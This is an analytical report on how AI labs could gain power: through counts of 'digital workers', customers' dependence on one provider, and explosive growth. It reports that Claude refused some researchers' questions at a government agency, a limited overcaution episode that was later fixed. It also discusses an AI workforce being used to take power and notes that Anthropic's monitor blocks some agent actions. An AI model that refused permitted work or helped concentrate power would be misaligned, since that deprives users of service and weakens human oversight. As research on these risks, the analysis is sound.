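workers = (computing per day ÷ computing per worker-hour) × success rate ÷ 8

Researchers often measure computing capacity in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, which average about three quarters of a word. Suppose a company's computers can produce 8 billion tokens a day, and its model needs 100,000 tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. The model can attempt 80,000 of these tasks a day, as many as 10,000 people could do in an eight-hour day. If it fails at 40% of them, it does the work of 6,000 people.

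Other counts start from the number of AI agents running at once, where an agent is one session of a model that works through a job in many steps. An agent that runs all week works 168 hours, as many as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs. If it also works at ten times human speed, it does the work of 42 people. But it then uses computing power about ten times as fast, so the company can run fewer agents. Speed mostly affects how soon a job is finished, and has less effect on how much total work the company can do.

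### Seven million digital workers

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* works through the calculation with figures for about September 2025, when OpenAI's main model was GPT-5. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI and the computing power it uses.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily tokens from its computing capacity and from its usage. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for running its models, enough for about 10²⁵ calculations a day. GPT-5 needed perhaps 100 billion to 600 billion calculations per token, which allows roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. For the usage estimate, ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day of perhaps 4,000 tokens each, and businesses that connected their own software to the model may have added 25% on top of that, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the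 two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

The number of tokens that equal a day's human work is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a GPT-5 token were worth as much as a human one, OpenAI would have 80 million digital workers. Epoch AI also looked at software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

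The table starts from a similar estimate and changes one input at a time. It uses 300,000 tokens for an hour's work, which is near the middle of the range for METR's tasks on a logarithmic scale.

| Input changed | Digital workers |
|---|---|
| None: 19 trillion tokens a day, 300,000 per hour of work, every task succeeds | 7.9 million |
| 1 million tokens per hour of work | 2.4 million |
| 100,000 tokens per hour of work | 24 million |
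| 30,000 tokens per hour of work (human thinking speed) | 79 million |
| 10 trillion tokens a day | 4.2 million |
| 100 trillion tokens a day | 42 million |
| Half the tasks fail | 4 million |

The count of equivalent human workers varies 33-fold depending on how many tokens an hour's work takes, even though OpenAI's model and computers stay the same. No single average suits every kind of work. GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person would use in thinking, but Quartz (2026) reported that Stanford researchers found coding agents use 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and reasoning about code.

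An older method divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's. At 10¹⁵ calculations a second per brain, OpenAI would have had the equivalent of about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but it is only 70 times smaller.

Estimates of how fast an AI workforce is growing also depend on how researchers measure capacity. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the ability of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips have more and faster memory, which helps agents work with long histories. If OpenAI's capacity grew at the same rate as the world's, the same 7 million workers would have become 32 million by the first measure and 18 million by the second. The higher figure may be too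 high, because one of Nvidia's newest chips achieved only about half the predicted throughput when Epoch AI tested it on a real model, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

The 7 million figure also covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees. People mostly hand AI only part of a job. In a survey summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five American workers said AI now did work they once gave to a coworker or contractor.

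### The country of geniuses

Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" also describes AI as a workforce that can be counted in human workers. He uses the phrase for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. He estimates that the computers used to train such a model could run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and says this matches the expected size of computing clusters by about 2027.

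A million copies working nonstop at ten times human speed would work the equivalent hours of 42 million full-time workers. At 100 times human speed, they would match 420 million. Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses who can take ten actions for every one of ours, which is comparable to 500 million people at normal speed. He introduces the 50 million with "say" and doesn't derive it.

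*Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of an AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. Those copies would do as many hours of work as 210 million people. But the projection assumes that the AI will be superintelligent by then, which can't be inferred from the amount of computing power. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier estimate that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at ten words a second each. At Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed, that would be the work of 1.4 million people, although GPT-4 could have done very few of their jobs unaided.

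Counting in workers also fails for the most capable models. If a model can prove a theorem that no mathematician has been able to prove, no number of average workers is equivalent to it.

Worldwide estimates are larger but are of little use for judging any one company. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from projected shipments of the fast memory that AI chips need, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. The chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using today's best models. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the figure is 8 billion. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

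OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A company with a tenth of the hardware in Li and Bye's estimate would have the hours of 14 million to 70 million people if it used all its chips to run agents and none to train new models.

### Why a count of agents isn't a count of workers

Companies disclose little about how many agents they run. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, according to Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. OpenAI says its researchers often run several sessions at once but gives no total. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that outsiders depend on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies for evidence about how far they have automated AI research.

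By hours alone, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would equal 126,000 full-time employees. But the number of running sessions doesn't measure how much useful work they finish. One engineer may start five agents on the same problem and keep the best answer. Some agents wait for a program to run, and others fail. Hardware tests have the same limitation. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI systems, measures how many coding agents a computer system can serve at a speed users will accept, and that number could be high even if the agents' code were useless.

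An experiment by Anthropic shows that comparing AI and human hours can be misleading. Nine agents worked on an AI safety problem for a total of 800 hours and closed 97% of the target performance gap, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents spent ten times as many hours and got about four times as far, so each agent-hour was worth less than half a human hour. But the last part of a problem is often the hardest, so the two researchers might not have reached 97% in ten weeks. The agents used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 per agent-hour. Their problem also had a clear score, which most jobs lack.

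Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent does each hour of a job correctly 95% of the time and nobody catches its mistakes, it completes eight hours without an error 66% of the time, but 40 hours only 13% of the time. In its Economic Index report on how people use its model Claude, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often at tasks that take people longer. Epoch AI's calculation leaves out this effect because it multiplies the tokens for a one-hour task by eight to represent a day.

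Models are improving at long tasks, though. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, notes METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle work lasting at least 16 hours with a 50% chance of success. That is close to the longest work METR's tests can measure. An employer who needed the work done properly every time would still have to check it.

The need for people to check AI agents' work limits how many agents a company can use. Human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Yet in one of the company's scenarios, firms of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If every ten hours of work needed an hour of human review, 100 people could oversee the work of only 1,000. To reach 10,000, they could spend only 36 seconds reviewing each hour of work, and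 to reach 100,000, less than four. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job can't make the whole job take less time than the remaining part does.

### Why labour and output can diverge

Even perfectly reliable AI workers would need physical things to work with. A thousand extra architects don't produce a thousand extra buildings if there are only enough cranes for one. Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any amount of each input. Let *C* be cognitive labour, meaning the thinking that people or AI systems do, and *K* be physical capital, such as machines and buildings. A simple example is:

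Y = 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/K)

When *C* and *K* are both 1, output *Y* is 1. If AI raises *C* to 100 while *K* stays at 1, output is 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 1.98. A hundredfold increase in thinking doesn't quite double output, and no further increase could take it past 2, because the 0.5/*K* term stays at 0.5.

The example belongs to a family that economists call constant-elasticity production functions. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily businesses can replace one input with another. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to machines, and businesses respond by using 2% more thinking per machine, the elasticity is 2. "Constant" means that it stays the same whatever the amounts of the two inputs. In general:

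Y = (0.5*C*^*r* + 0.5*K*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/elasticity

The first example has an elasticity of 0.5, so *r* is −1. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of *C* × *K*.

The table shows what happens when cognitive labour rises a hundredfold and one company's AI supplies 99 of the 100 units. It assumes the company sells them at the competitive market price, which is the value of what one more unit would add to output.

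| Elasticity of substitution | Total output | The company's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 49.5% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 90% |
| Unlimited (thinking can fully replace machines) | 50.5 | 98% |

The company has 99% of the cognitive labour in every row, but its share of output ranges from 1% to 98%. When cognitive labour can't easily replace machines and buildings, adding more of it soon increases output very little, and most of the income goes to the owners of the machines and buildings. The company could earn more by holding back some of its AI or charging a monopoly price.

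Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, because no economy has ever had a hundred times as much cognitive labour. The closest row will also differ between industries. A software company needs few machines beyond its computers, while a farm needs land and tractors however clever its managers are. Businesses could also loosen the bottleneck over several years by reorganising and building more machines.

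The same uncertainty affects forecasts of what AI companies will earn. Li and Bye estimate that if a fifth of the computing they project served paying customers at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, or 2% to 4% of GWP. They warn that demand may not keep up, which would leave a glut of agents. Today's prices are also unlikely to last, since Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year.

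The gap between the value of the work AI does and what its owner earns may be larger than in Amodei's example of a company that charges a fifth of what human workers cost. Epoch AI calculates that an hour of debugging might cost $50 to $100 from a software engineer and $1 to $10 from GPT-5.

### Why a workforce may matter more for power

A large workforce could give its owner a lot of power even if it produces a small share of world output. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak to build the first atomic bombs. Its leaders had to keep those people willing to work, as Amazon's managers do. The owner of an AI workforce would only need to pay for chips and electricity.

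The owner could also reassign AI workers much faster than human ones. An insurance company can't turn its claims staff into lobbyists or security researchers in a week, but a general model can do all these jobs to some standard, and its owner only has to change the instructions. Amodei suggests that his country of geniuses could divide its efforts among software, cyber operations, research on physical technologies, building relationships and statecraft. Lobbying and hacking might bring in no revenue, so a company that moved its agents into them could gain influence while its share of world output fell.

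A small part of an AI workforce could outnumber the staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI estimates at about 10,000 in total. If OpenAI had moved 1% of its 7 million digital workers to AI research, it would have had 70,000 there, seven times as many. Epoch AI calls the 7 million "peanuts" compared with the world's labour force.

But some of these jobs have bottlenecks. Digital researchers need computing power for their experiments, which would leave less for running the researchers themselves. Phil Trammell argues, in a report that Epoch AI summarises, that progress may also depend on how well millions of researchers can divide up a problem and combine the results. Lobbying is limited by how much time officials have, since a minister can't read a hundred times as many briefing papers.

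The lack of a physical body could be the most serious limit on an AI workforce that tried to take power. Amodei replies that AI systems could control existing robots and vehicles or design new ones, and that people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met. His reply is stronger for hacking and persuasion, which an agent can do entirely through a computer, than for holding territory or running a power station. An owner who needs people for such physical tasks still has to pay or persuade them. If customers rent most of the agents, they decide what the agents do from day to day, unless the owner takes the agents back.

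An AI workforce might not fully obey its owner. Amodei describes AI models as unpredictable and hard to control. At Anthropic, a monitoring system checks every action by agents on the internal platform before it happens. Raj reported that in August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people see roughly 50 of the most serious. An owner who wanted to misuse the workforce would still need the people overseeing it to cooperate, but if 100 employees can supervise the work of 10,000, far fewer people could refuse.

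## Control through customers' dependence on one AI provider

An AI company can pressure the customers who rent its agents by threatening to switch the agents off. Provider dependence is the output those customers would lose if one company withdrew its models, minus whatever they could replace in time. Even a provider with small sales can have this power over a large part of the economy.

### Trade as a source of power

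In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade can give one country power over another. Any country can threaten to stop trading with another, and the threat gives it influence when stopping would hurt the other country more. Hirschman called this the influence effect. According to the economist Barry Eichengreen, a dominant state could arrange its trade to produce it.

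Suppose a small country sells 60% of its exports to a large neighbour, which gets only 2% of its imports from the small country. If trade between them stopped, the small country would have to find new buyers for most of its exports, while its neighbour would have to replace only a small share of its imports. The harm to the small country would also depend on how long it took to find those buyers. Its government knows this, so it may do its neighbour favours without anyone mentioning trade.

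The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang have measured this kind of power between pairs of countries. They compare how much each country depends on imports from the other, giving more weight to goods that are hard to buy elsewhere. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports that China has unusually strong influence over its trading partners, while the United States, which has the largest share of GWP, has less influence than the size of its economy would suggest.

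### Measuring what customers could lose

A simple version for an AI provider multiplies three numbers:

output at stake = customers' share of GWP × share of their work done on the provider's models × part of that work they couldn't replace within a set period

Suppose a provider's customers produce 20% of GWP and do 30% of their work on its models. If they couldn't replace a quarter of that work within six months, the output at stake would be 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.25, or 1.5% of GWP ($1.92 trillion a year). If the provider's revenue were 0.1% of GWP, or $128 billion, the output at stake would be 15 times its revenue.

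The last number in the formula depends on the period and on how well customers have prepared. The table keeps the provider's customers and revenue the same and varies only the part customers couldn't replace. The percentages in brackets are assumptions.

| Customers' preparation | GWP at stake after a day | After a month | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider and no fallback | 5.4% (90% not replaced) | 3% (50%) | 1.5% (25%) |
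| A second provider already in use | 2.4% (40%) | 0.6% (10%) | 0.12% (2%) |
| A second provider, and an open model on their own computers | 1.2% (20%) | 0.3% (5%) | 0% (0%) |

An open model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. A developer can stop releasing new versions but can't take back the copies people already have.

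The figures in the table are annual rates, so the total loss depends on how quickly customers recover. If they lose all the work at first, which is 6% of GWP, and the unreplaced part halves every 90 days, the total loss is 6% × (90/ln 2)/365, or about 2.1% of a year's GWP, which is $2.7 trillion. If the unreplaced part halved every week, the total would be 0.17%, or about $210 billion.

A single customer can often switch AI providers in a day, but rivals may not have the capacity to take on all of a provider's customers at once. Suppose a provider that did 40% of all AI work withdrew, and its rivals, which did the other 60%, could raise their output by a tenth. They could take on 6 of the missing 40 percentage points, so 85% of the withdrawn provider's work would go undone, even if every customer had a contract with a rival. Cloud companies that had rented computers to the withdrawn provider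 could lease them to its rivals, but that would take time. Customers who switched to open models would also need computers to run them.

The formula also assumes that output falls in proportion to the work lost. Output can fall much further if the rest of a business needs that work to continue. If tasks are as hard to substitute for one another as in the first production function of the previous section, output is 1/(0.3/*x* + 0.7), where *x* is the fraction of the AI's work that still gets done. When three quarters of that work gets done, output falls by 9%, close to the 7.5% that simple multiplication gives. When only a tenth gets done, as on the first day for customers without a fallback, output falls by 73%, compared with 27% by simple multiplication.

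### How dependent customers were in 2026

The best regular data come from Ramp, which handles card payments and invoices for American businesses and tracks which AI companies they pay. In October 2026, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026).

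Only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI. Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of all the businesses, or half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both. Earlier in the year the overlap was 16%, up from 8% a year before (Kharazian 2026, *Anthropic's breakout month*). Many businesses therefore already have a second provider, the addition that makes the biggest difference in the table.

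Ramp's data overrepresent early adopters, and they count the firms that pay for AI, not how much they use it. Shares of spending are less even. In December 2025, Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had 40% of what businesses spent on connecting their own software to language models, and OpenAI 27%, down from 50% (Axios, *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead*, 2026).

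Spending is also concentrated among customers. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. He finds that these are largely venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. The top 1% of firms spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spends $16.32. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. The share of work done with the models must therefore be tiny at most firms and very large at a few.

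Even heavy users of AI mostly still have people who could take the work back. Ramp's economists compared AI use across the week, reasoning that agents working alone would keep running at weekends. According to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), Sunday's share of AI use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Employees apparently still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

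Contracts don't tie customers down much either. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian writes that businesses that have seen the large deals say the customer has the stronger position, and that AI companies offer discounts to get commitments. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use, which customers can cut without cancelling anything. Of its customers, 43% had switched from another provider, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026).

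Ramp has an interest in promoting this picture. PYMNTS's *Stripe and Ramp Are Betting on AI Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes how Ramp and the payments company Stripe both launched services in August 2026 that send each task to whichever model does it best. Even so, these services do make switching easier.

Open models are a weaker fallback so far. Only 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI in June 2026 used platforms that serve open models, and 96.4% of the businesses using those platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Firms can also run open models on their own machines, which Ramp's payment data would miss.

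There is little evidence from interruptions in service. In spring 2026 Claude's service got worse because Anthropic was short of computing power, but the share of businesses using Anthropic still rose, to 34.4% in April, according to the newsletter item *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*. Customers may have found Claude hard to replace, or the problems may have been too mild to make them switch. Anthropic, a leading provider, was struggling to serve its own customers, so it could hardly have taken on all of OpenAI's as well.

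A rough estimate suggests that customers' dependence on Anthropic still puts only a small share of GWP at risk. Suppose its annualised sales of $68 billion bought work that would have cost five times as much from people, the ratio in Amodei's imagined labour market. That is $340 billion of work, or 0.27% of GWP. If customers couldn't replace a quarter of it within six months, they would stand to lose about 0.07% of GWP, slightly more than the company's own sales. If people would have cost 20 times as much, which is possible for some coding work, the loss would be about 0.27%.

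### Cutting off a customer

AI companies have already cut off customers, or said they would, when a rival was about to buy them. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to find Claude capacity through other companies and steer users to other models. After OpenAI's purchase fell through and another company bought Windsurf, Anthropic restored its access.

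Cursor, a larger coding tool, got much more notice. SpaceX, which also owns SpaceXAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end Cursor's contract, and proposed 12 November as the shut-off date. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided but said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime, which ruled out GPT-6 Astra.

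OpenAI said it acted because it couldn't trust Musk's companies to follow its terms. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI used OpenAI's models to train its own. The companies also compete directly, so cutting off a rival's product would make commercial sense even without a breach.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of user traffic and that the two companies were in talks. He complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Developers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Truell had reason to play down the threat, but a tool that offers several companies' models is designed to keep working if it loses one.

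Neither provider seems to have demanded anything in return for continued access, so these cases are evidence that providers are willing to withhold their models, but they are little evidence of how much providers could extort by threatening to. They also show that a customer's dependence can suddenly become a problem when somebody buys the customer, even if its use of the models hasn't changed.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

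In the largest dispute so far, a government customer put more pressure on its AI provider than the provider put on it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the department wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the department wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

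On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the department bar contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. In August a federal court in California ruled that his use of one law was invalid and that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, but the restrictions still expose contractors who rely on Claude to legal risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

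The appeals court's reasoning is close to Hirschman's. Under the law it applied, the government only has to show that a supplier's actions could deny, disrupt or limit something the government believes it needs, even if the supplier isn't hostile, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026). The department feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would breach its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The refusals were limited, and Anthropic later fixed the problem.

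The department gave itself until 30 September, nearly seven months after the designation, to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Officials may have set a generous deadline, so seven months is at best an upper limit on how long replacement takes. Still, it is much longer than the day or two a small business might need to change its subscription.

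Anthropic and the department each had alternatives, so neither could make the other give way. The whole contract was worth about 0.3% of Anthropic's current annualised sales, and the company's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, during the dispute. The department had also given contracts to OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025.

### Rules for suppliers that banks depend on

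Financial regulators have gone furthest in writing rules about dependence. A 2023 British law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then jointly oversee the supplier. They can gather information, assess how well it would cope with disruption, and make and enforce rules for it, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). Banks and insurers remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

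The Treasury made its first four designations in July 2026, naming the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* (2026). Form3, which runs payment systems for banks, is much smaller than Amazon. It qualifies because of what would happen if its service stopped, so a threshold based on size would miss it.

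The European Union has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act and has designated 19 suppliers, including the big cloud companies. Neither the EU list nor the British one includes a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google makes its own models and Microsoft sells OpenAI's through its cloud, but the British regulators oversee only the services they consider systemic, so designating either company doesn't automatically cover its AI.

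A Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey found third-party AI in 53% of the most important systems at British financial firms (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). That figure covers all outside suppliers, so it doesn't show how much the firms depend on any one of them. The parliamentary committee that scrutinises the Treasury recommended in January that the Treasury designate critical AI and cloud providers, and said after the first designations that the Treasury might need to name specific AI firms later (Mondaq, *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*, 2026).

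The regime is designed to deal with breakdowns. Regulators can make a supplier test its backups and report incidents, which would limit the damage from an outage. They would have much less power to act against a provider whose service never failed but whose managers told ministers which laws they disliked.

### Whether the threat is worth anything

There are good reasons to doubt that a provider could turn its customers' dependence into power. If the provider in the illustration cut everyone off, its customers would lose 7.5% of their output, but the provider would lose all its revenue and be ruined long before they were.

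Anthropic also depends on its largest customers. Two unnamed customers brought in nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). SpaceXAI is Anthropic's largest supplier of computing, according to Ramp's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption*, so Musk's companies could hurt Anthropic by withholding it. This may explain why Anthropic treated Cursor differently from Windsurf. When OpenAI gave Cursor notice, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said Anthropic would provide more computing for Claude in Cursor, even though a competitor now owned Cursor.

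Using the threat also encourages customers to escape it. Hirschman criticised his own early work on this point in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978). He argued that a dependent country has more reason to work at escaping than the dominant one has to prevent it, because the relationship matters more to the weaker side. After Russia cut gas supplies to Europe around the invasion of Ukraine, for example, the European Union reduced Russia's share of its gas imports from about 45% in 2021 to about a fifth in 2024. But Europeans paid very high prices in the meantime, and an AI provider that wanted a single concession might not mind losing the customer two years later.

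A provider can also threaten customers one at a time. A bank that adds $10 billion of value a year would, like the other customers in the illustration, pay the provider 0.5% of that, or $50 million. If the provider cut the bank off for six months and the bank lost 7.5% of its output over that period, the bank would lose $375 million. The provider would lose $25 million, or 0.04% of its sales over the same period. The bank would therefore be better off making almost any concession that cost it less than $375 million, and if it conceded before being cut off, the provider would lose nothing.

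The most serious argument is that such influence may never become visible. An official who knows that hospitals and tax offices run on one company's models may write a softer rule for that company without being asked. A researcher who counts service cut-offs would miss this influence because no cut-off occurs. The blog post *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* takes Anthropic's success in its disputes with the government as evidence that an indispensable technology already gives its owner this kind of power.

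The September ruling is a problem for that reading, since the government won and its restrictions stayed in force. As Hirschman would expect, the Pentagon reacted to what Claude might refuse to do in future, but it did so by leaving. In the discussion below the post, its author makes the narrower claim that the leading company's bargaining power is very high if it has a meaningful lead over the second. The lead matters because an official who worries about a provider can tell the department to buy from somebody else if a comparable model is on sale, but otherwise has to weigh the provider's wishes.

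In 2026 most customers did not depend on one AI provider, because many already paid two whose models did similar work. Staff who can do the work themselves may matter as much as rival models, because no AI company can withdraw them. If a firm dismisses those staff and their skills go out of date, its provider gains more control over it, even if the firm's bill stays the same.

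## Whether one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world

A country or company that outgrew the rest of the world would produce more than everyone else combined, so it would control most output directly rather than through customers who depend on it. The United States, today's largest producer, makes about a quarter of world output, and its share changes slowly because no large economy grows much faster than the rest for long. Some economists and AI researchers think advanced AI could make growth accelerate, so that a leader's share would keep rising until it neared 100%.

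### How AI could make growth accelerate

A country usually gets richer by adding machines and buildings and by finding better ways to use them. Adding machines alone helps less and less, because there aren't enough workers to run them. If labour earns 60% of income and the number of workers stays fixed, doubling the machines raises output by only about 32% (2^0.4 = 1.32). Doubling the workers too would double output, but a country can't produce workers the way it produces machines.

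AI and robots that could do every job would remove this limit, because their owners could use profits to buy more of them, which would raise output and profits again. Suppose $4 of computers, robots and buildings produces $1 of output a year without human workers, and the owners reinvest 40 cents of it. Ignoring wear, the equipment grows by 0.4/4, or 10% a year, and output grows at the same rate. That is several times faster than the world economy grows now, but the growth rate stays constant.

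Growth is superexponential when the growth rate itself rises, which requires research to speed up as well. If AI researchers found a way to make the same $1 of output with $2 of equipment, growth would rise to 20% a year. The larger economy could then pay for more AI researchers, and their discoveries would raise the rate again.

Economists had models like this long before modern AI. Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that for most of history a larger population had more ideas, which let the world feed a still larger population, so growth sped up over thousands of years. The acceleration stopped when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restart it, because extra income would again add workers, this time AI systems.

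In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones present models in which growth can explode if machines take over enough of production and research. But if one essential task resists automation, it holds back the whole economy however cheap everything else becomes, much as a shortage of machines capped output in the production function used earlier to count AI workers. In Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's more recent *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, automation speeds up growth so gradually that output in 2040 is only about 4% higher than it would otherwise have been. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07% a year is also small.

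Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and thought explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but they didn't think high confidence in it was justified. Much of the disagreement is about whether some essential tasks will still need people. Jones and Tonetti leave some tasks to people for decades, while those who expect explosive growth usually assume AI has automated physical work as well as thinking.

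### From a lead to nearly everything

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, applied these models to rivalry between countries. He calls the piece speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly. If his argument is right, the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

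Davidson begins with countries that neither trade nor copy one another's technology. Each one's output follows the same equation:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country that is twice as large grows twice as fast. The table shows the results for countries that start with 60 and 40 units of output, with k set at 1/1,200.

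| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5% | 40 | 3.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 10% | 60 | 5% | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 20% | 80 | 6.7% | 75% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 100% | 109 | 9.1% | 92% |
| 19.9 | 12,000 | 1,000% | 119 | 9.9% | 99% |

The leader takes ten years to double its output, then five, then two and a half. By year 20 the equation gives it infinite output, which no real economy could have, so something must limit growth before then. The leader's final share depends on when that happens. If neither country can grow faster than 10% a year, the leader reaches that rate ten years before the follower and ends up with 73% of their combined output. A limit of 20% would leave it with 88%. To reach 99%, its growth would need to keep accelerating until its output doubled about every year and a half.

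Davidson likewise says that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything. He thinks this is possible, and that AI labour and physical infrastructure could eventually double in weeks. If growth peaks at 10% a year, one country would probably gain a large and lasting lead without making everyone else's output negligible.

### Why trade moves the mark to half

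If no countries traded, the largest one would eventually outgrow the rest combined, whatever its initial share. For example, if a leader started with 25 units of output and five other countries with 15 each, and k stayed the same, the leader's share of the total would rise from 25% to 87% in 47 years.

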